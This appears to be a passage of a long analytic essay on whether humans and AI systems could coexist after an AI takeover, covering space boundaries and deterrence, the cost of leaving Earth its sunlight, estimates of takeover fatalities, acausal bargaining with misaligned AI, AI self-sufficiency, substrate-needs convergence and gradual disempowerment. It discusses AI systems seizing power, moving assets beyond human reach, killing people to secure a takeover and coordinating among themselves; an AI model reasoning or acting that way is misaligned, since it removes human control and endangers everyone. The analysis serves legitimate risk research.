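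The edge of space would be an unusually clear boundary between humans and AI systems. Machines, unlike people, can run without air or water, and most of the solar system's energy and raw materials lie beyond Earth. If AI systems kept to space and humans to Earth, people could govern themselves and no AI system would harvest the biosphere. Such a boundary, if it held, would therefore give humans more control over Earth than trade would, but they would still have little say over the rest of the solar system.

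This arrangement would be hard to reach because AI systems will start out on Earth. Goldstein points out that their data centres may stand inside human cities, so the two sides wouldn't begin with separate territories. Whoever controls space can also build far more power stations than Earth has room for, and can block sunlight or drop rocks on the planet without sending anyone across the boundary. An agreement to give space to AI systems would therefore create the kind of power shift that makes agreements fail.

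Slow expansion would reduce that danger. If the space economy doubled every year, it would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years, while an Earth economy growing by 3 per cent a year would be only a third larger. Humans who foresaw this would have a strong reason to attack at the start. Goldstein would therefore cap increases in AI capabilities and limit AI systems' ability to improve other AI systems. A large fleet of ordinary machines can be as dangerous as a small fleet of clever ones, so for a boundary in space, the parties would probably also need to limit the number of factories.

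Any such limit would need monitoring fast enough to detect violations early. A hidden factory that doubled its capacity every month would be about 1,000 times larger after ten months, so a yearly inspection could come too late. Factories could also be hidden in many parts of the solar system. The Sun blocks our view of anything directly behind it, so humans would need observation posts far from Earth, and they might need help from AI systems to run them. Even with perfect monitoring, humans would still need some way to respond to violations.

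Humans could deter an attack without being able to win a war. Suppose Earth's materials and sunlight are worth 10 units to the AI side, and humans could destroy 30 units' worth of its factories before losing. Attacking Earth would leave the AI side worse off, however rich it was. But if it moved its most valuable factories to the asteroid belt, humans might be able to destroy only 2 units' worth, and the AI side would gain by attacking. Complete separation could therefore make peace less stable, because it would put everything the AI side valued out of human reach.

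Salib and Goldstein argue that humans should increase their ability to inflict losses on AI systems as those systems become more powerful. Goldstein also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for published "price lists". Goldstein's version would match each human city to a computing centre that the AI side would lose if it destroyed the city. Both ideas would require AI systems to keep valuable equipment where humans could attack it, even once they could move it. They might agree to this while they still depended on Earth, but they would have little apparent reason to continue once they could leave safely. Other AI systems might punish one that crossed the boundary, though they could also decide to share what it took. If nobody could inflict serious losses on the AI side, the boundary would last only as long as the AI side saw too little to gain from Earth's sunlight and materials,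 or cared enough about life there to give them up.

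## What leaving Earth its sunlight would cost, and who might pay

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Some supporters of rapid AI development therefore argue that superintelligences would leave the planet alone, because the rest of the Solar System offers so much more. Yudkowsky replies that the small size of a sacrifice is not a reason to make it. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault wouldn't hand over $77 merely because he could spare it. He could afford about two billion different things at that price, but he buys very few of them because he doesn't want the rest.

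So the size of the Solar System alone can't protect Earth. An AI system, or someone able to pay it, has to want life on Earth to continue. The less the AI system would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight, the weaker that wish can be and still be enough, so the amount is worth estimating.

### The price of a gap

Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun and just large enough to reach Earth. If R is Earth's radius and D is its distance from the Sun, Earth covers an area of πR² on a sphere of area 4πD². Its share of the light is therefore

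πR²/(4πD²) = (R/D)²/4.

Earth's radius, R, is about 6,370 kilometres and its distance from the Sun, D, is about 149.6 million kilometres, so R/D is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ and Earth's share of the Sun's output is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. AI systems would give up this share if they surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm) and left a gap exactly the size of Earth.

Earth moves, so the gap would have to move too. Collectors could carry engines and get out of the way as Earth's line of sight to the Sun swept past. Otherwise the builders would have to leave a band open along Earth's whole orbit. The band would be 2R wide and 2πD long, so it would take up

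4πRD/(4πD²) = R/D

of the sphere, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. That is about 94,000 times as much as the moving gap.

Both figures are for collectors as far from the Sun as Earth is. Collectors closer in would need less material but would have to leave a much wider gap, because light reaches Earth from the whole face of the Sun, which is 109 times as wide as Earth.

| Design | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
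|---|---|---|
| Moving gap, collectors at Earth's distance | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Moving gap, collectors at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Open band, collectors at Earth's distance | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
| Open band, collectors at Mercury's distance | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

The two Mercury rows assume that nothing farther out catches the light that passes through the gap and misses Earth. A second layer of collectors would reduce this loss, as would mirrors that sent Earth the light it had lost. Even so, the most wasteful design gives up about 16 million times as much sunlight as the least wasteful, so a wish to leave Earth its sunlight could be strong enough to justify one design but far too weak to justify another.

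Keeping humans alive would take much less energy than keeping Earth sunlit. Yudkowsky points out that humanity needs only 800 billion watts, at about 100 watts a person, which is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI system that cared slightly about people and not at all about other species could move people into shelters and let the oceans freeze. Humanity would survive, but most of the biosphere would die, and people in the shelters would depend on the AI system for everything.

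### Costs that sunlight leaves out

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 18 trillion watts of power. If AI systems built their factories on Earth and doubled this power use every year, the waste heat would equal 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight in less than seven years and warm the planet by about 0.7°C. After about 13 years it would equal the sunlight Earth absorbs, and the average temperature would rise to around 70°C. To prevent this, AI systems would have to move most of their industry into space early, even if building on Earth were faster.

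In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. How much a month matters depends on how a system values the future. If it plans over 10 billion years and values them all equally, a month's delay loses about one part in 120 billion of the total value. If it values each year 10 per cent less than the one before, the same delay loses nearly 0.9 per cent, about a billion times as much. Greenblatt adds that impatient systems would have more reason to accept a deal from humans.

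AI systems might also want the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* argues that a very advanced AI would turn at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into computers, other machinery and fuel, probably within 10,000 years. Leaving a gap in the solar collectors would then no longer preserve Earth's sunlight. Earth would need artificial light and a way to stay in a suitable orbit as the Sun lost mass.

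An AI system may give up the most by sparing people before any of this, during the takeover, because killing them could make it more likely to succeed. Failed attempts could kill many people as well. A slight concern for humans would do almost nothing to prevent these deaths, and could protect people only once the system's power was secure. A system that valued human survival at a billionth of what it gained from taking over would kill everyone if that raised its chance of success by more than about one in a billion.

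### How little concern would be enough

In 2023, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares debated online whether AI systems would have even this much concern. Christiano meant a narrow kind of kindness, in which an agent spends a small share of its resources on giving existing weaker agents what they want. He argued that humans spend well over a millionth of their resources this way, and that nobody has good reason to be confident that AI systems would spend a million times less.

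Christiano accepted that humans are only one example, but he saw other reasons why AI systems might turn out slightly kind. They learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and training rewards them for treating people well or at least seeming to. A mind with many unrelated preferences is also more likely to have one that favours weaker agents. Because acting on a tiny preference takes almost no resources, selection for more capable systems would hardly act against it.

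The debate was often about shares as small as a trillionth of an AI system's resources. If the system never left the Solar System, a trillionth would be too little for even the gap that gives up the least sunlight, which needs about 450 times as much. But if it expected to control a galaxy of 100 billion stars like the Sun, a trillionth would be a tenth of one star's output, which is more than any design in the table needs. The system would have to be willing to give up resources for Earth now based on what it expected to control much later.

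Soares replied that an AI system could care about humans in many ways, most of which would not benefit them. It might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful would survive. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI system might likewise prefer to remake humans into something it liked better.

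Christiano answered that ordinary helpers stop when the creatures they're helping hate the result. An AI system wouldn't need a complete theory of human welfare to work out that people don't want to be killed. Soares partly conceded, and came to think it more plausible that a misaligned AI would keep humans and change them in some direction it preferred. He put the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 or more.

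Christiano seems to have the better argument here, because humans can say what they want and "don't kill us" is an easy request to understand. But the human example is less reassuring than he suggests, because people spend far more on raising and killing animals for food than on protecting them. An AI system's treatment of humans would depend on the sum of its preferences about them, and a slightly stronger wish to use them for something would easily outweigh a small amount of kindness.

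Christiano himself doesn't think kindness would make a takeover safe. In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that the chance of a takeover killing billions was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". AI systems that care a little might fail to coordinate, or fighting during the takeover might kill most people. Keeping humans alive might take more resources than expected, and some systems might be in a hurry or want humans to suffer or die.

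Greenblatt reaches similar figures with a more explicit calculation. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AI systems which took over would have at least a slight reason to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else would pay them. He sees about a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68 per cent, so he concludes that slight reasons would protect people from industrial expansion about 70 per cent of the time. After allowing for systems that care more strongly, deaths during the takeover and systems that want people dead, he expects about half of humanity to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent.

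Others make much the same argument with very different numbers. One reader of Greenblatt's notes gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AI systems would have even a slight reason to spare people, compared with Greenblatt's 85 per cent. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expected about 89 per cent of people to die in a takeover, partly because he doubted that misaligned systems would calmly weigh what they stood to gain and lose. All of these figures are guesses, but they show that people disagree mainly about what AI systems would want, since hardly anyone disputes that a patient system would give up little by sparing Earth.

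### One caring AI among many

In a multipolar world, life could survive even if most AI systems were indifferent to it, as long as one was willing to compensate the others. Suppose a system that values life holds 0.1 per cent of all resources, and the rest want only compensation for the light they give up. Compensating them for the gap that loses the least light would take 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ of its holdings, equivalent to 45 cents for someone with $1 million. An open band at Earth's distance would take about 4 per cent, which the system would give up only if it valued life highly. An open band at Mercury's distance would take more than seven times everything it owned.

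If AI systems respect each other's property and keep their bargains, a small minority that cares about life can buy protection for it. This is one of the better arguments that peace among AI systems would help living things. Humans would survive in this case as dependants of a friendly system, with little control over the arrangement.

The arrangement's weakness is that other systems could demand far more than they would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. Suppose the caring system would give up a tenth of its holdings, or 0.01 per cent of all resources, to save Earth. The others could then bargain for anything between the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of all resources they would lose and 10⁻⁴, which is over 200,000 times as much. A system with no use for Earth's light could start building collectors in front of the planet just to demand resources for removing them. If the caring system agreed, others could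 do the same. A firm policy of refusing would discourage such threats, but a rival that doubted the policy might test it, and life on Earth would suffer the consequences.

Preserving humans also takes more resources if some systems want them gone. Soares's essay mentions one possible motive, that people who have built one superintelligence might build another. Suppose a system with 1 per cent of all resources would give up a thousandth of its holdings to be rid of humans. To change that system's mind, the caring system would have to offer at least 1 per cent of its own holdings. The caring system could instead promise to stop people from building new AI, which might take fewer resources but would take an important decision away from humans.

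A race between AI systems could make protecting Earth too great a sacrifice. Suppose several systems are each doubling in size every month, and one pauses for a month to move its factories off Earth. It would end up half the size it would have been, so it wouldn't pause if it were willing to give up only a millionth, or even a hundredth, of its resources to protect Earth. If all the systems paused together, none would fall behind and each would lose only a month. *On Eating the Sun* argues that competing systems would have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly, while coordinated ones might be more careful about steps that are hard to reverse. It predicts that both would eventually use up the Sun. Coordination can greatly reduce what a system gives up by sparing Earth, but at least one system must still want to spare it.

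### Payment from minds an AI system never meets

The compensation might also come from outside. The blog Slate Star Codex describes two players in a prisoner's dilemma who can't communicate, but who each have a computer that perfectly simulates the other's brain. If each can see that the other would make and keep a deal to cooperate, both can cooperate. Writers on decision theory call this acausal trade, because neither player's action affects the other's.

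David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns this idea into a specific proposal. If humans build a superintelligence that shares their values and go on to settle a large part of the universe, Matolcsi wants them to run many realistic simulations of societies about to build AGI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators give it 10 real planets to use as it likes if it spares the humans and permanently changes its own code so that it can never harm them. If it harms them, or delays the change while it investigates whether its world is real, it gets at most a computer to run on.

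A misaligned AI in the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of the simulations. Let p be the probability it gives to being in a simulation of this kind. By sparing Earth, it gains 10 planets with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p. If it cares only about the number of planets it controls, it should spare Earth when

10p > 1 − p,

which means when p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A reward of 1,000 planets would lower the threshold to about 0.1 per cent. *Message to Any Future AI* contains a similar idea, that an AI system which can't rule out a test of its benevolence should always behave as if someone were watching.

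Soares sees no reason to think that anyone running such a simulation would reward kindness to humans. He also thinks that successful civilisations may be far too rare to buy the others' survival. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success needn't believe that 20 per cent of worlds like ours succeed, just as someone unsure how a coin has landed needn't think it could still land either way. If success now required 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, only about 1 world in 4 × 10²² would manage it, and the survivors would hardly have the resources to buy a single star for the rest. Matolcsi doubts that the outcome is so nearly settled. He adds that the simulators could start from the world of 200 years ago, when it was much less settled.

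Soares also pointed out that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer, since one misaligned AI might want paperclips and another might want giant gold obelisks. This objection is weak against Matolcsi's version, because the simulators can observe the AI and let it choose what to do with its planets. A more troubling objection is that the survivors might prefer to spend their resources on themselves. Matolcsi answers that a small group could provide enough resources, and he promises to contribute if he lives to see that future.

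The proposal seems coherent, but it depends on how an AI system would estimate p, which nobody can predict. If the system thought that other simulators would reward it for destroying Earth, their offers could cancel out the original one. The proposal also works only if the system acts on such reasoning. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that agents who follow acausal decision theories won't necessarily acquire more material resources, so competition among AI systems may not favour them.

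Matolcsi would give the AI the full 10 planets only if it left people free on Earth, and he would deduct something for each person killed in the takeover. He would still give 2 planets for the survival of some free human population. The AI would also have to prevent people from building another dangerous AI or otherwise wiping themselves out. Under the best of these terms, humans would keep their planet and run most of their own affairs, but an AI they hadn't chosen would decide which technologies were too dangerous for them.

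## Mutual dependence and competition between machines and living things

An AI system that didn't care about living things, and wasn't paid to spare them, might still keep them alive if it needed them to run. No AI system today can run for long without people to mine the materials for its chips, operate the power stations that supply it and replace the parts that fail.

### What AI systems need from people

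In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes a test for whether this dependence has ended. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. She writes that to keep running, AI systems would need robots to maintain their power supply, chips and buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. More efficient software would let them fit more copies on the same hardware and put off some of this work, but those gains would run out.

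AI systems that killed everyone before they could do all this would soon stop working. *Self-sufficient AI* therefore treats self-sufficiency as a precondition for deliberately causing human extinction, and *understanding and tracking developments in robotics* makes the same point about harming the people who maintain the hardware. This protection is unusually firm because it holds for nearly any long-term goal an AI system might have.

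However, it covers only the people whose work the machines need. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Forty million would be about 0.5 per cent of humanity. The true number is probably larger, since chip workers also need farmers, doctors and plumbers, but it is unlikely to include everyone.

Dependence on human workers also doesn't guarantee human control. The journalist Timothy Lee imagines a society in which an AI system makes all the major decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so it can tell them what to do. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but thinks it could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers. He expects such a society to need tens of millions of workers. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots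 did the rest of the work. A small group of volunteers or captives could then keep the machines running, and the AI system's dependence on people would no longer protect everyone else.

### How soon robots could do the work

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

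Part of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their brains, which are improving quickly. Lee is more worried about their bodies. A human hand has a great many touch sensors, moves precisely and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Six years before the debate, Lee wrote about delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.

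Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. If no robot ever wore out, there would be 100 million of them after about 13 years. If each lasted only a week, it would take about 19 years to have that many working at once. Poor durability would delay that total by only about six years, as long as output kept doubling. Lee's doubt is about whether output would keep doubling, because few firms would buy a robot that wore out in a week.

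He also points to tacit knowledge, know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She adds that superintelligent systems might bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves.

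Once AI could do all human cognitive work, the change might be fast. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses United States government data on purchases among 402 industries to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because there is little point in building factories without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. A machine economy could build its own workers. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

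The first few years would be slower. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and he thinks factories might even employ more people during the boom. His calculation assumes that AGI already exists and can control robots well, so it doesn't settle Cotra and Lee's dispute about dates. But it suggests that human labour could lose its importance soon after AGI arrives.

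Binder also considers what happens if some tasks are hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. People in those last jobs would have strong bargaining power, since a strike could stop production. But that power would also give employers and AI systems the strongest reason to automate those jobs.

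### What keeps partnerships in nature stable

Many species depend on each other for long periods without contracts or courts. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism. Mutualisms are always open to cheating, because a partner that takes the benefit and does less of the work can grow faster. Several natural mechanisms limit such cheating.

A host can keep a partnership useful by choosing its partners. The Hawaiian bobtail squid hatches without light-producing bacteria and collects them from the sea. It feeds them in a special organ, and their glow hides its silhouette from predators below. Each dawn it expels about 95 per cent of them, and the rest multiply again during the day. In laboratory experiments, mutant bacteria that can't make light enter the organ but fail to maintain their numbers.

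Another way to maintain cooperation is to punish cheats. Soybean roots house bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In 2003, the biologist Toby Kiers and colleagues replaced the nitrogen around some of these bacteria with argon, so they couldn't provide the plant with usable nitrogen. The plants seem to have responded by cutting the bacteria's oxygen supply, and these bacteria produced only about half as many offspring as those that still had nitrogen.

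Partnerships are closest when both sides reproduce together. Aphids carry bacteria that make nutrients missing from plant sap, and each mother passes the bacteria directly to her young. The bacteria have lost many of the genes they would need to live elsewhere. Anything that kills the aphid also kills its bacteria, so the two have nearly the same interests.

People can already choose AI partners to some extent. Customers switch between systems, and developers retire those that perform badly. But an AI system might behave well only while people are testing it, whereas the squid's bacteria can't fake their glow. AI systems could also choose among people. If one country imposed strict controls, they might prefer to work in another with looser controls.

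Punishment works as long as people can switch systems off or withhold chips from them. Both powers weaken as machines learn to supply themselves.

Reproducing together would be the most reliable tie between humans and AI systems, but it is the hardest to arrange. Developers now make new AI systems largely because people pay for them, so the spread of these systems depends on human prosperity. That dependence would end if AI systems ran their own chip factories. Engineers might try to build systems that could never make chips without people, but an AI system could relearn a missing skill from a textbook, while bacteria have no similar way to recover a missing gene.

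Soybeans grown with plenty of nitrogen fertiliser form fewer of the root nodules that house nitrogen-fixing bacteria, because the plants can get nitrogen without feeding the bacteria. Robots could similarly give AI systems a substitute for human work, so the partnership between humans and AI seems stable only while that work is hard to replace.

### Would machines need the biosphere?

Even machines that had no use for human workers might need other living things. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, the scientist James Lovelock predicted that electronic beings much cleverer than people would want to preserve life on Earth to keep the planet cool. He had long argued that living things help to regulate the climate, and he thought that machines, like organic life, would need that help as the Sun slowly grows brighter.

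Living things cool the planet because plants and microbes speed up the breakdown of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. A 1989 estimate suggests that Earth would be 15°C to 45°C warmer without this effect. If life died out, most of that warming would take hundreds of thousands of years, though some would come sooner as dead plants and soils released their carbon. Machines could shade the planet in response, since blocking about 2 per cent of sunlight would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. A civilisation that could surround the Sun with solar collectors could easily do that, or move its computers somewhere colder.

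Lovelock's argument therefore applies best to machines that have to stay on Earth and can't yet control its climate. Even then, it only supports keeping plants and microbes, because humans contribute nothing to the cooling. Lovelock didn't expect humans to remain in charge.

Machines might also keep the biosphere as insurance. A severe solar storm could destroy much of their electronics but leave most living things unharmed, and surviving humans might then build new machines. The value of this insurance depends on whether the new machines would share the old ones' goals. Suppose an AI system estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster, a 10 per cent chance that humans would then rebuild AI, and a 10 per cent chance that the new AI would share its goals. Keeping humans would raise its expected achievements by about one part in 100,000. If its solar collectors were at Earth's distance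 from the Sun, that gain would justify leaving a gap that moves with Earth to let sunlight reach it, but not leaving a band open along Earth's whole orbit. A sealed store of spare machines on another planet would be better insurance, because those machines would be sure to share the system's goals.

Living things are also a source of knowledge, produced by more than 3 billion years of evolution that nobody could repeat quickly. Much of this information is easy to copy, though. If there are 9 million species of plants, animals and other complex organisms, with an average of a billion letters of DNA each, their genomes would fit in a single data centre. Ecosystems and human societies contain much that isn't in DNA, so a curious AI system would probably learn more by leaving them alone for a while. Once it had learned what it wanted, it would no longer have this reason to preserve them. It might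 also need only a sample, such as a few forests and a few thousand people.

### Landry's argument that coexistence is impossible

The philosopher Forrest Landry goes further and argues that self-sustaining machines would eventually make Earth uninhabitable, whatever their makers intended. He first argues that everything people trade comes down to physical labour, intellectual labour and reproduction. He expects robots to supply the physical labour and AI systems the intellectual labour. Machines will also build more machines, so human reproduction will be of no use to them. Humans will then have nothing to offer machines in exchange for being left alone.

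In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry argues that machines need different conditions from living things. He gives the example of chip factories, which have to keep out dust and moisture and so exclude people as far as possible. He expects advanced manufacturing to require temperatures, pressures and chemicals that are increasingly hostile to life. Oxygen and water, which living things need, corrode metal parts.

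Landry then argues that selection will spread these conditions. Machines that are better at maintaining and multiplying themselves will become more common, even if no machine wants to multiply. Jim Rutt, the host, imagines 10,000 early AGIs in 2050, of which only a few tend to expand. If a group of 10 grew by 20 per cent a year and the number of others stayed the same, the expanding kind would number about 91,000 by 2100, or 90 per cent of the total. At first, companies and armies would drive the process by building whatever worked best. Later, the machines would drive it themselves, and according to Landry they might need only a tenth of human intelligence to do so.

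Landry calls this process substrate-needs convergence, a substrate being the physical material a mind runs on. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts it with instrumental convergence, in which an agent seeks resources because it has worked out that they will help it reach its goals. In substrate-needs convergence, the pressure comes from outside the agent, as some machine parts and designs survive and others disappear. Peace among AI systems would not remove this pressure, because systems that trade and never fight can still outgrow one another.

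Humans could survive for a time behind a barrier separating them from the machines, but only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it, and they would have no reason to. Landry also believes that no engineering method can control the process forever. He puts the risk over roughly the next thousand years above 99.99 per cent. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

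### Could AI systems hold the process back?

The step about hostile conditions seems weaker than the rest of the argument. Silicon melts at about 1,400°C, but only the furnace has to be that hot, and heating the whole planet would waste energy. Chip factories today operate near large cities and use a lot of clean water. The greater danger is probably that a growing machine economy would use up land and energy and pollute what was left.

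A more important objection is that capable AI systems could detect the selection and stop it. Selection needs variation, and computers can copy information very accurately. Suppose an AI system stores its goals in three places, and each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in a year. If the system always repairs a copy that differs from the other two, the chance that two or more copies fail in the same year is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance of losing the majority is about 1 in 100 million. A system with the goal of protecting living things might therefore keep that goal for a very long time.

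Landry's defenders reply that accurate copying isn't enough. An AI system that learns has to change, and so does its hardware as parts wear out and better ones replace them. Its effects on the world also depend on many things outside its code. They add that nearly every machine would have to show restraint, since a few that didn't could outgrow the rest.

Animals face a similar problem when a cell divides without restraint and outgrows its neighbours, which is how cancer begins. Yet bowhead whales, which have far more cells than humans, can live for about 200 years because their bodies are good at preventing and removing such cells. AI systems could cooperate to police one another in the same way. If a rogue system started with 0.1 per cent of all industry and doubled every year while the others did not grow, it would need ten years to match them, which would give them several years to detect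 and stop it. The others would need goals that favoured stopping it, though, and faster growth would give them less time.

Defenders can answer that every whale eventually dies, and that any safeguard will fail if it has to last forever. This is true if the risk stays constant. A 1 per cent risk of failure in each century adds up to about 63 per cent over 10,000 years and approaches certainty after that. But if better safeguards halved that risk every century, the total could never exceed 2 per cent, however long the machines lasted. Landry's figure for the next thousand years would require a risk of about 60 per cent in every century, and the selection argument doesn't seem to establish a risk that high.

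Landry also relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some property, such as being safe. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs that they have designed to be easy to check. Landry's defenders object that nobody could restrict an AGI to writing only such programs. That is a serious practical difficulty, but not a proof of impossibility.

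One critic asks why Hindus in India still protect cows after many centuries if selection always defeats restraint. An economic explanation is that the custom helps the poor, because a family with too little land to graze a cow can let it wander and feed elsewhere. Restraint may last longest when it also benefits those who practise it.

The selection argument is still a useful warning that friendly goals in the first AI systems might not be enough, and that machines would need some lasting way to limit their own growth. But Landry's claim that no such limit could work goes well beyond what he has shown.

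### A condition for living side by side

Ecologists have a simple model of two species that compete for the same resources, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. It can show how tight a limit on machines would have to be. Let N1 be the amount of life and N2 the amount of machinery. K1 and K2 are their carrying capacities, the most of each that the world could support without the other. Each unit of machinery uses up room for a12 units of life, and each unit of life uses up room for a21 units of machinery. The growth rates are then

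life: r1 × [1 − (N1 + a12N2)/K1]

machines: r2 × [1 − (N2 + a21N1)/K2],

where r1 and r2 are how fast each would grow with unlimited room.

To see when both can last, imagine that machines have filled the world and only a few living things remain. N2 is then equal to K2, and N1 is close to zero. Life can recover only if a12K2 is less than K1. By the same reasoning, a few machines can spread through a world full of life only if a21K1 is less than K2. Stable coexistence therefore requires

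a12 < K1/K2 and a21 < K2/K1.

If K1 is 10 and K2 is 100, life and machines can coexist only if each unit of machinery displaces less than 0.1 units of life (a12) and each unit of life displaces less than 10 units of machinery. The machines' survival is hardly in doubt, so the limit on a12 is the one that matters, and it becomes stricter as K2 grows. The table gives the amount of life that remains in the long run if living things don't displace any machinery.

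| Life displaced per unit of machinery (a12) | K2 = 100 | K2 = 500 | K2 = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Making machines cleaner by a fixed factor would not protect life for long if their capacity kept doubling. Lowering a12 from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the K2 at which life dies out from 200 to 10,000. If K2 doubled every year, as output does in Binder's automated economy, this 50-fold improvement would delay extinction by less than six years. For life to last, machines would have to stop growing, grow elsewhere or keep reducing their impact as fast as they multiplied.

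The model leaves out mutual benefit, although machines currently depend on people. It also ignores location. If 99.9 per cent of machines were in space and had no effect on Earth, the average a12 would be a thousand times lower than if they were all on Earth. Machines in the model also cannot choose to stop growing while there is room for more. An agreement among AI systems to limit their numbers would amount to a lower K2 and could save living things even if a12 stayed the same.

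Finally, the model treats all life as one quantity, so a value of 5 could mean that half the members of every species survived, or that microbes flourished after people and forests had gone. Real ecosystems can also collapse suddenly instead of shrinking smoothly. The model is better for showing why growth matters than for predicting which species would survive.

### Institutions that no longer need people

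Humans could lose their influence over society well before machines compete with them for living space. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without human work and thought. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on people may matter more.

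In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI systems did the work, most of the money now paid to workers would go elsewhere, and companies would increasingly produce for whoever received it.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States provided schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to shoot. Governments that live on oil money need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less, and Binder warns that full automation could make every state resemble an oil state. Ideologies also depend on people. An ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them, but it could survive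 if machines were able to spread it.

Attempts to solve one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Firms and countries that kept people in important roles might lose out to those that didn't.

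Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little influence. The paper compares their position to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools for making and sharing their art but remain marginal in the countries around them. In the more severe one, people can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities, which could end in extinction. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked and cooperated with all the others.

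The evidence that institutions serve only those they need is mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. Pensioners in rich countries neither work nor fight, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. These examples show that rights can outlast the dependence that helped produce them, but Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and pensioners have working children who expect to retire one day. No country has yet reached the point of needing hardly any of its citizens, so it is unknown whether their rights would last.

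Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes plenty of feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it. People who expected to lose their jobs or their vote would organise, and their reaction would depend as much on what they believed about AI as on what it did. He compares this to a bank run, in which a false rumour can ruin a healthy bank. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before very advanced AI exists.

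This seems a fair criticism of any forecast in which people become irrelevant without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether people would notice and coordinate, but doubt that this would be enough, partly because AI could help governments predict and suppress protests. Resistance would also be less effective as machines took over more of the work. A general strike could halt most countries today, but would achieve little if the economy no longer needed the strikers' labour.

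## How AI systems could bind themselves to cooperate with each other

Several of the routes to war described so far begin with a promise that the other side has no reason to believe. AI systems might be able to make believable promises in cases where people can't, because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read, copy, or run to see what it does. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traced this double role to John von Neumann and used it to show how selfish players could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

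People already make conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, which each side promises to honour if the other does, and sellers' promises to match a competitor's price. A program can carry out such a commitment without the court that a contract usually needs to enforce it.

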